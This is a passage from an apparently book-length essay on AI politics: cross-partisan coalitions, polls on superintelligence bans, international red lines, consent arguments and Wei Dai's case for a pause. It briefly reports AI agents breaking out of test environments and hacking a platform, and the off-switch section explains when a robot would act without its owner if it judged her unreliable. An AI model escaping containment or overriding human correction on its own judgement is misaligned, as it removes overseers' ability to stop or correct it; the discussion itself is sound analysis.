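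The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had always dominated earlier conferences on AI and society. The institute had also tried working with the industry. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the 23 principles from its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and all three now lead companies racing to build more powerful AI.

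Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly the participants agreed. They opposed weapons that kill without human involvement, companies that profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and legal personhood for AI. Even the least popular position in the final text had the approval of 94 per cent of those present, or all but about five people. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that if they got AI wrong, they would never get to argue about their other differences. Yudkowsky and Soares say something very similar about the Cold War, although these participants agreed on much more than one demand.

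The 94 per cent figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because Tegmark chose the guests and left out the people most likely to object. But it does show that people who disagree about abortion, taxes and Donald Trump can agree on a long text about AI within three days.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, contains 33 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility and accountability of AI companies. By 5 December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed it. The individuals include Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They now also include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI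 company DeepMind, even though the industry was excluded from the drafting.

The number of organisations makes the coalition look larger than it is. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes the teachers' union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA alongside a sports photography website, and it repeats some names. But some signatories are revealing. The New Atlantis, which published the complaint that people should deliberate about ends before choosing a path, signed without waiting for that deliberation. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also signed, even though the declaration covers 32 matters besides superintelligence.

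### Agreeing with the spirit

Signing commits people to less than the full text of the 33 principles. The published text says signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles, then lists only the five headings before giving the details.

A text this long may need such loose wording, because asking for support in spirit lets people sign even if they reject one or two items. Suppose that each of the 33 principles had exactly 94 per cent support, and that objections to different principles were unrelated. About 13 per cent of participants (0.94³³), or 12 people out of 90, would accept every principle. The true figure was probably much higher, because most principles had more than 94 per cent support and the same few people may have objected to several. But the calculation shows why Yudkowsky and Soares worry about packages.

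Some signatories stated reservations. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies would need more work before they could become policy. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the principles and added its own statement, which called work "an essential element of human dignity" and denied that AI adoption is inevitable. Someone who hopes AI will let people live at leisure could sign the declaration but would have to reject this statement.

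Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed a declaration that includes a call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, but six months later he declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar bill. He may have had good reasons, since the bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly and the declaration doesn't define it at all. Whatever his reasons, supporters of a ban can't assume that all 908 signatories of the declaration would support a particular bill.

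### What the poll asked

On 19 and 20 February 2026, the institute and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online. Some questions asked them to choose between two opposing statements. The broadest pair went roughly as follows:

- **Statement A:** AI should serve people and not replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships have protection, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harms.
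- **Statement B:** AI progress should move fast and avoid heavy rules. Safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

Eighty per cent chose A and 10 per cent chose B. Eighty-nine per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose A, as did 73 per cent of Trump voters. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, far too small to change the result.

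The wording is a bigger problem. Statement A combines several popular things and mentions no downsides. A voter who wants strong privacy rights and also wants AI companies to find cures quickly has to choose one statement or decline to answer. Neither statement mentions China, delayed medicines or lost growth, so the poll shows which direction people prefer but not what they would give up for it. Like Ana and Ben, two voters could both choose A and then disagree about a ban.

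Respondents also rated individual principles, which explains most of the differences between published accounts of the poll. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), gave higher figures than The Verge did.

| Account | Highest support | Other figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | 80%: humans stay in charge and prevent harm to children, families and communities | 69%, the lowest: AI must not create monopolies |
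| Hardin | 83%: humanity must remain in control of AI | 77%, the second highest: no exploiting of children through emotional attachment |
| Future of Life Institute's summary | 85%: humans can understand, limit and override AI systems | 69%, the lowest: several items, including a prohibition on superintelligence |

Hardin's account doesn't match the institute's summary, in which the most popular principle had 85 per cent rather than 83, and a requirement that AI identify itself as artificial had 78 per cent, more than the principle Hardin puts second. Nguyen's two figures match the choices between paired statements, while the 85 per cent comes from a rating of a single principle. These differences are small and don't change the finding that large majorities preferred the declaration's side of each question.

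Among voters, 69 per cent supported the prohibition on superintelligence and 9 per cent opposed it, which leaves more than a fifth on neither side. An industry campaign could still persuade many of them. The institute reported no results on legal personhood for AI, although that principle needed testing more than most.

### Harms and values among the 33 principles

Someone who holds the harm-first view could accept many of the principles without a theory of the good life. Other principles rely on a judgement about what matters, and people who care just as much about preventing harm could reject them.

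| Mainly names or prevents a harm | Asserts a contested value |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI systems must have an off-switch | Humanity must remain in control |
| Companies must test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thinking | AI should not supplant the relationships "that give life meaning" |
| AI must not control weapons of mass destruction | AI systems must not be legal persons, or be designed to deserve it |
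| Companies can't use AI to escape legal responsibility | Everyone should share broadly in the prosperity AI creates |

An off-switch is useful to anyone who might want to stop a machine, whatever their reason. The principle that humanity must remain in control goes further, because it would apply even to an AI system that governed better than people do. Dan Faggella, who would gladly hand the future to a worthy successor, could support an off-switch today and still reject permanent human control.

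The principle on family also covers friendship, faith communities and local ties. A state doesn't need to know what gives life meaning to ban chatbots that trick lonely people into paying for affection. But this principle would also count against an AI companion that deceives nobody and whose user is content. An atheist may question the inclusion of faith communities but would probably still sign.

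The declaration's principle on personhood denies AI systems any legal standing and demands that nobody design them "such that they deserve personhood." These two parts are in tension, because the second implies that a machine *could* deserve personhood. If a company built such a machine anyway, the first part would still deny it legal standing, and the declaration would then protect humans by wronging the machine. Someone who thinks conscious AI would be a great good could object to both parts.

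The preamble is openly about values too. It promises AI tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential" and support human flourishing, and it condemns an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. That condemnation excludes successionists and transhumanists who only want to alter themselves.

The declaration only partly supports the harm-first view. Its supporters didn't have to settle their differences about religion or the economy, but they went well beyond a list of harms and agreed that humans should come before machines. Sigal Samuel could reasonably call that the beginning of a new humanism, and it took a weekend's worth of meetings rather than a generation. But "humans first" was easy to agree on with no successionists present, and it leaves open nearly everything the participants normally fight about. It may be too vague to guide a law on AI companions.

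### Where the allies parted

Allen is now a senior fellow at Humans First, a group that tried to turn this kind of agreement into a movement. In March 2026 it gathered dozens of people in a New York church hall. Allen represented Trump's supporters, and Jeremy Ornstein, known from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement, was one of the organisers. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) recounts that a month later the group announced it would become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

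Kremer thought the original idea was good in theory but wouldn't work, because the left and the right use different words and organise differently. She didn't mention any disagreement about what to ban. If her account is right, people can agree on a rule and still find it very hard to work in the same organisation. That is a bigger problem for a mass movement than for a vote in Congress, where members only have to support the same bill.

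Each side also describes the enemy in its own way. *Pro Human Declaration*, a petition run by the progressive campaign group Ekō, seeks a million signatures for the declaration by attacking billionaires who are "infiltrating the highest levels of government" to keep AI unregulated. Kremer attacks billionaires too, but for banning Trump from their platforms and silencing doubts about the official account of Covid. A shared opponent can keep a coalition together for a while, but the coalition might break up if one of those billionaires changed sides.

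A policy dispute arose in Florida, where Humans First supported an AI Bill of Rights that would have stopped children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. According to Spitfire News, the bill passed the state senate, but the speaker of the house refused to hold a vote. Its opponents included people who object to age checks and digital identity cards. A company can't easily tell which users are children without checking adults too, so a law that protects children may require everyone to hand over personal data. The declaration supports both child protection and control over personal data, and its signatories have not agreed on which should take priority.

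Other critics doubt that the coalition is genuine. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, set up the project from which Humans First grew, and its early funding came from a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, accused the group of repackaging regulation for a new audience, saying "you can change the wrapper on a product". Kremer replied that Moskovitz hadn't given the centre money for several years and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. In September, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported a broader version of this charge. Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety fears and whose warnings renewed interest in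 regulation.

A campaign's funding is weaker evidence of its supporters' sincerity than their later behaviour, and on that second measure the institute's earlier efforts are discouraging. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that more than 30,000 people signed the institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced systems. One was Musk, who gave up nothing by signing and then founded an AI company of his own. Fewer members of the 2026 coalition have a commercial reason to defect, but most members also have no AI project they could stop.

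### What changed in votes and laws

The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, but as a charity it couldn't endorse candidates. It gathered its allies again in September for a "Pro-Human Assembly". Curi's list of speakers included Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Casar, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Curi concluded that it was "far from settled" whether such alliances would produce policy.

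The November midterm elections gave the coalition some reason for optimism. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) describe the decline of Leading the Future, a campaign group that investors and an OpenAI executive launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. It reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, while groups that favour safety rules had become major funders. After the vote, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reported that Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered and that the pro-safety groups had won widely.

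Hashim also judged that AI decided few people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins for many other reasons. Alex Bores of New York, who made AI safety central to his campaign, had lost his primary in June. Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier AI early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then Trump's signature. If the law passes, the broad coalition may deserve some credit for making it safe for Republicans to support the law, but the Democratic victory will have mattered more.

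Voters changed the law most directly on data centres, which none of the 33 principles mentions. They passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict these buildings, which house the computers AI companies use to train and run their systems. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. People object to data centres because of electricity bills, water, noise and the loss of farmland, and some because they fear AI. They don't have to share the same reasons to vote for the same measure. These votes support the harm-first view and Garcia's side of the argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, because voters acted on harms they could see locally. The measures may still slow the development of superintelligence, unless companies build in other states or abroad.

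The coalition has had less success with the president. On 18 May, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before companies released them. The same month, Trump cancelled a ceremony where he was expected to sign an order on AI regulation. Democracy Now! reported that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had warned him about the order. Their access to him may have given them more influence than the supporters who signed the letter.

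### Red lines and the Manchester Compact

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours to ban everywhere. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Unlike the meeting in New Orleans, this campaign welcomed the industry, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese AI company Z.ai signed.

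The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and consider this an advantage, arguing that even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. They give examples, such as forbidding AI to launch nuclear weapons or impersonate humans, but they don't endorse any particular line and would leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. That made the call easier to sign, but it postponed the most difficult part, deciding what to forbid. A government that wants to forbid AI mass surveillance and one that relies on it can both support red lines as long as the lines remain undefined.

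By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached an agreement. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. His timetable would run almost a year past the campaigners' deadline.

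According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of 194 speakers at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Ministers had concrete examples to discuss from that summer, including a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

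The United States refused to accept a global rule based on these fears. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Chatham House (2026), a foreign-policy institute in London, had argued in March that international AI governance had failed because the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, not because of a lack of foresight. It therefore advised states to prepare for what they could agree on after an AI crisis. If the institute is right, agreeing on values or on a list of harms would not remove the main obstacle, which is the pursuit of national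 advantage.

Chatham House also warns that the UN, which works by consensus, could negotiate "to the lowest common denominator" on AI. The campaigners use the same phrase as a recommendation. Both can be right, because the value of a minimum that every state accepts depends on whether it forbids the worst systems or only those nobody wanted to build. Smaller groups of states could go further. The Chatham House article *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from a summit in Geneva to connect such groups without creating a world regulator. But a group without the United States or China would leave out the countries where companies are most likely to build superintelligence.

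In November 2026, Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, which is meant for the G20. Its principle is that humans must always keep control of AI, and its four guardrails cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

A government could test compliance with some of these more easily than others. An inspector can find out whether a company reported a dangerous incident, but not whether AI has been "a force for good". The word "always" is more controversial than it seems, because it rules out a voluntary handover to AI systems even if people someday had good reason to trust them. Most governments would sign anyway, as few expect to propose such a handover. It will be harder to get Trump to accept a commitment specific enough to constrain an American company. The G20 normally needs consensus, so he could insist on vague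 wording or refuse to sign.

Incident-reporting rules are the most likely to survive that negotiation, because people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up can both want to know when a system has escaped. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds such rules in places with very different politics. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of a model or a loss of control. New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and China's frameworks also require rapid reporting. In October, a new American body called the Super Intelligence Force asked an official to set up incident reporting at the federal level.

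The Center on International Cooperation noted that the United States and China had also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents by early October. This is the closest governments came in 2026 to the Cold War cooperation that Yudkowsky and Soares admire. Like the hotline, it addresses a danger both rivals fear without requiring them to agree on ideology or stop building anything.

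## Agreement as a condition for building advanced AI

Governments hear about an AI incident after a company has built the system that caused it. Many campaigners in the 2025 and 2026 coalitions want a stricter rule for superintelligence, under which nobody may build it until certain people have agreed. They want legislatures to forbid it without waiting for that agreement. Most countries regulate medicines this way. A company has to convince a regulator before it sells a new drug, but the regulator doesn't need a consensus to keep an untested drug off the market.

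This resembles the weak values-first view, because permission waits and restraint doesn't. The difference is in what people have to agree about.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in force until two conditions hold. There must be "strong public buy-in", and scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

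Neither condition requires people to agree on what is good. Scientists don't have to decide what a system is for to judge whether engineers can control it. One voter may accept superintelligence because she wants a cure for her son, and another because he hates his job. Their approval would be an incompletely theorized agreement, but it would still count under the Statement.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration repeats both conditions but changes a word. The version on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, requires scientists to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably". Scientists might well agree that a careful team *could* build a safe system while still expecting the leading company to cut corners, which would satisfy the declaration but not the Statement.

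The Sanders and Casar bill has no such conditions. It would ban superintelligence permanently, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), so the ban would remain even after a scientific consensus unless Congress repealed it. Supporters of the Statement and of the bill can vote the same way today and disagree later if scientists ever reach such a consensus.

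The signatories listed in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* include Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, the former military chief Mike Mullen, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. About 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures come from a parallel petition by Ekō.

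The signatories needn't agree about whether the conditions should ever be met. Someone who thinks humanity must never be surpassed, as Leo XIV does, can sign because the conditions seem remote, while someone who wants superintelligence in ten years can sign because the conditions seem achievable.

### How much buy-in there is

Few Americans approve of building superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, conducted shortly before the institute released the Statement. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. A year later, Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building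 superintelligence.

Americans are less united about what should happen instead, and their answers depend heavily on the options they are given. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody can evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. In June, a majority of the 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or letting companies do as they choose.

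Yet Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that contains an outright ban. The article appeared 13 days before the sponsors unveiled the bill's text, so respondents can only have judged a description of it. Part of the conflict may also be only apparent, because "powerful AI" covers systems that people already use and "superintelligence" doesn't.

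Opinion also differs by party. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. If only one party came to support building superintelligence, a bare majority might approve, but few people would call that strong buy-in.

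According to Transformer, 30 per cent of Americans think that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Unless some of them change their minds, public buy-in can't exceed 70 per cent, even if scientists agree that the technology is safe. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that a majority thought superhuman AI would be developed. People who think something is inevitable may stop objecting to it, and a pollster could easily mistake their resignation for approval.

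### The argument from consent

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". The complaint relies on the following argument.

1. Building superintelligence would expose everyone alive to a grave risk.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their agreement.
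3. The people exposed have not agreed.
4. Therefore developers must wait until they do.

The first premise is about facts. If building superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 800 million. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight. Someone who believes the lower estimate will see no more need for a vote on superintelligence than on a new motorway.

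The second premise can't cover every risk. A driver slightly endangers each pedestrian she passes without asking their permission. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson tried to explain why this is acceptable. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. The pedestrian benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and puts others at similar risk when he drives.

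Hansson's rule could permit a company to build superintelligence without asking anyone, if the gains were large and fairly shared. At present a few shareholders would gain far more than most of the people they endanger, so the rule supports the campaigners. But a government could change that by giving everyone a share in the company, and the campaigners would then need another reason to insist on a vote.

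A ban also exposes people to risks they haven't accepted. A woman with a slow cancer may lose her chance of a cure because a legislature banned the AI system that might have found it. If every grave risk requires the agreement of the people exposed to it, the ban requires her agreement too, and a government can then neither allow the system to be built nor ban it.

So the argument needs a reason to treat the two risks differently. The usual one is Gert's distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, which utilitarians reject. A better reason may be that patients can often take a risk that falls only on themselves, while nobody can do that with superintelligence. Since 2018, US law has let some dying patients try drugs that regulators haven't approved, largely because those patients bear the risk themselves.

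Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, as Olle Häggström pointed out. If one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people, any of whom could hold out for a reward. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that when more people have to agree, fewer are harmed by a decision they opposed, but everyone spends longer bargaining. They concluded that a group should require larger majorities for decisions that could hurt the losers more. By that reasoning, superintelligence should need much more than 51 per cent support. The word "strong" in the Statement also suggests a large majority, but the Statement doesn't set a figure. With 30 per cent of Americans opposed forever, supporters could just about reach a two-thirds majority but not three-quarters.

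Someone who votes no and loses hasn't consented, however large the majority. The second premise therefore has to be weakened to require only that a grave risk be approved by a fair procedure in which the people exposed can take part. That is easier to defend, since democracies already decide on wars and nuclear power stations this way. But an American referendum would still leave out about 96 per cent of the people at risk. Häggström's worldwide majority would avoid this, but nobody knows how to hold such a vote.

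Somebody would also have to declare that scientists agree and that the public has bought in, but nobody is responsible for doing so. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but they disagreed about who should regulate AI. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

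A legislature could write a test into law, requiring, for example, that nine in ten independent researchers put the risk of catastrophe below 1 per cent and that two-thirds of voters then approve in a referendum. The test would be crude, and a company might try to win the referendum with its own persuasive AI. It would still be better than leaving "consensus" undefined, which would let people argue indefinitely about whether scientists had reached one.

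### Wei Dai's argument for a pause

Wei Dai would not be satisfied by a referendum, because the public can be wrong. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* describes him as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency. He has long written about decision theory and AI safety. His main concern is *metaphilosophy*, the study of how philosophy makes progress and how to tell whether a philosophical answer is right. His argument has roughly these steps.

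1. In the AI transition, people will have to act on open philosophical questions, such as which minds can suffer, and some of their mistakes will be permanent.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to answer such questions or to check an answer.
3. Developers can train AI well where feedback is quick and clear, as in programming. So AI will probably create new philosophical problems faster than it helps to solve them.
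4. Going through the transition in this condition therefore risks a moral catastrophe, even if the AI systems do what people tell them.
5. A pause would give people time to become better at philosophy, or to build AI that is good at it. So they should pause now.

The fourth step separates Dai from people who fear only a loss of control. Dai considers the transition "enormously risky, even if we have corrigible AIs helping us". Corrigible AIs are systems that let people correct them. He describes a philosophical dispute as a tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies, which grows exponentially. An AI system could extend the tree far beyond what anyone has time to read. Officials who had to decide next month whether to protect AI systems from suffering would be tempted to accept an AI system's answer, and they couldn't check whether it was correct or merely persuasive. He compares alignment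 teams that have no philosophers to engineers building a particle collider without physicists.

William MacAskill accepts much of this but disagrees about the length of the pause. In an online exchange, Dai argued that without a pause of perhaps several decades, people probably can't reduce some risks, such as the mistreatment of AI systems, concentrated power and manipulation by AI, to an acceptable level. MacAskill asked why the aim should be an acceptable level instead of as much improvement as possible. He favours slowing down, and especially pausing when AI reaches roughly human level, but he thinks the first months matter most. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, lengthening the most dangerous period from six months to a year achieves as much as lengthening it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier.

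Dai replied that a good future may require people to solve several problems correctly. To illustrate, he used 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) as the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years, and compared it with that formula raised to the fourth power, the chance of solving all four of four independent problems.

| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
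|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four problems, it adds slightly more (27 percentage points, compared with 25), so stopping after ten years would miss much of the benefit. Going from six months to a year adds only about one point.

Much of the difference between Dai and MacAskill comes from their assumptions about who does the research. Dai's formula uses a steady rate of progress per calendar year, as might happen if humans did most of the thinking. MacAskill considers a period when a lot of AI labour is already available, so an extra month could be worth years of ordinary research. Another participant estimated that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI could help. Dai asked why there should be only one pause, since an early one could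 set a precedent and create the institutions for a later one. The other participant worried that an early pause that produced no results would make the next one less likely.

Dai has conceded that AI might speed up philosophy more than the natural sciences, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That counts against his third step, although he still doubts that anyone could tell real progress from clever argument. People can't check an argument about consciousness the way a computer can check a mathematical proof.

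The most damaging objection is that the pause might never end. A commenter on Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it. If philosophy moves as slowly as Dickens believes, a pause that lasts until philosophy is finished would be a permanent ban. Dai's condition is somewhat less demanding. He has suggested ending a first pause when people can build aligned AI that is competent at philosophy and strategy, which wouldn't require them to have settled ethics themselves. But they would still need a test of philosophical competence, and designing one is part of the unsolved problem.

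Dai's standard is the most demanding in this debate. Agreement alone wouldn't meet it, because people can agree on a mistake. Yet he wants immediate political action because the questions are so far from settled. By his reasoning, a parliament that shares his view of philosophy should not postpone a vote on AI limits.

### Whether safe AI needs a definition of flourishing

Some people think humans must agree on values before building advanced AI, for an engineering reason. An AI system given a goal will sacrifice anything the goal leaves out if doing so helps even slightly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In a simpler case, people with 16 waking hours a day value both output and free time, but an AI manager's goal includes only output.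 If every extra hour of work adds a little output, the manager will schedule all 16 hours.

A more capable system would carry out an incomplete goal more thoroughly. According to this argument, the makers of a superintelligence therefore have to describe everything people value, which amounts to defining flourishing. Since the system would affect everyone, everyone would have to agree on the definition.

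Some argue that developers need an agreed definition of human values to build superintelligence safely. If so, nobody can safely build it yet, because nobody has such a definition. The argument therefore gives no reason to delay a ban. Its opponents deny that developers need the definition.

One alternative is to build systems that people can correct, so that mistakes in their goals don't have to be permanent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell showed how this might work in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot doesn't know exactly what its owner wants. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40 per cent chance of leaving her 10 points worse off. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If the robot proposes the action first and lets her switch it off, she will stop it in the bad cases, so proposing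 it first is worth 6. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch, even though nobody has told it what a good life is.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and its owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, or 2 when she is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the robot thought she was wrong more often than that, it would do better, by its own estimate, to act without her. A superintelligence might consider most humans that unreliable. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues examined several ways to make a system accept being switched off and found that none fully worked.

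Making AI systems correctable also leaves undecided who gets to correct them. A president with an obedient superintelligence could impose one view of the good on everyone else. That is a reason for public control over the power to correct these systems. People can agree on rules about who holds that power while disagreeing about what the systems should ultimately do.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that rational people would agree on a single ethics even under ideal conditions. They would replace the search for one set of values with the question "How can we live together?" An AI system would learn what is appropriate in each setting, much as people learn to speak differently at a funeral than in a bar. Communities could adapt the system to their own customs, and several overlapping authorities would govern it.

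They compare society to a patchwork quilt whose patches can have any pattern as long as the stitching holds. The stitching stands for the ways people learn norms, adapt them and resolve conflicts. They answer the charge of relativism by saying that, although norms differ from place to place, researchers can rigorously study which methods keep disagreements from escalating. They expect these methods to bring new ideas as well as peace, because people who spend less effort on conflict have more left for innovation.

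But a stable society can be unjust. Many slave-owning societies had well-understood norms and lasted for centuries. Somebody has to decide whose conflicts count, and if AI systems or animals have interests, norms that humans worked out among themselves may leave those interests out. Human norms also depend on people being able to punish each other. An employee who insults the mourners can lose his job, but people might be unable to punish a superintelligence. The proposal by Leibo and colleagues therefore suits a world of many AI systems with limited power much better than a world with one system that nobody could resist. The Statement's signatories fear the second world, so the proposal gives them little reason to lift the ban.

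### Heritable gene editing

Scientists have already tried to make a technology wait for both safety and social agreement. In 2012 they learned to use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and within three years a Chinese team had used it on human embryos that couldn't develop into babies. Doctors might one day remove an inherited disease this way, but the child's descendants would inherit the change.

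In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. No one set out how to recognise that consensus. The Superintelligence Statement also requires both safety and public agreement.

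In the same month, the US Congress, without waiting for agreement, forbade the country's drug regulator to consider any application to edit embryos for pregnancy. It did this through a clause in a spending law, so it has to renew the ban each year.

The second condition weakened within 14 months. In *Human Genome Editing* (2017), the US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine concluded that doctors might be allowed to run trials if a couple had no reasonable alternative for avoiding a serious disease and regulators supervised the trials strictly. The report asked for continuing public participation but no longer required consensus. In *Altered Inheritance* (2019), the philosopher Françoise Baylis objected to this change. She thought the decision belonged to everyone, and that building a consensus meant working through disagreements rather than winning a unanimous vote.

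The biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of the gene-edited twin girls in November 2018, on the eve of a second summit in Hong Kong. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent him from passing it to his children, so the twins ran a risk for almost no benefit. Their parents had signed consent forms. A third edited child was born the next year, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison.

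One man was therefore able to break the condition. Chinese guidelines had prohibited what he did but carried no serious penalty, and China later made it a crime. The damage was limited to three children and their possible descendants.

Scientists then disagreed about which condition to restore. The organisers in Hong Kong called for a path towards responsible trials. *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (2019), by Eric Lander, Baylis and 16 colleagues, asked countries to stop for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if its government consulted other countries and judged that there was a broad consensus among its own people. In 2020 an international commission organised by the American academies and the Royal Society asked only for "extensive societal dialogue" before a country decided, a condition that a government could meet whatever people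 said in the dialogue.

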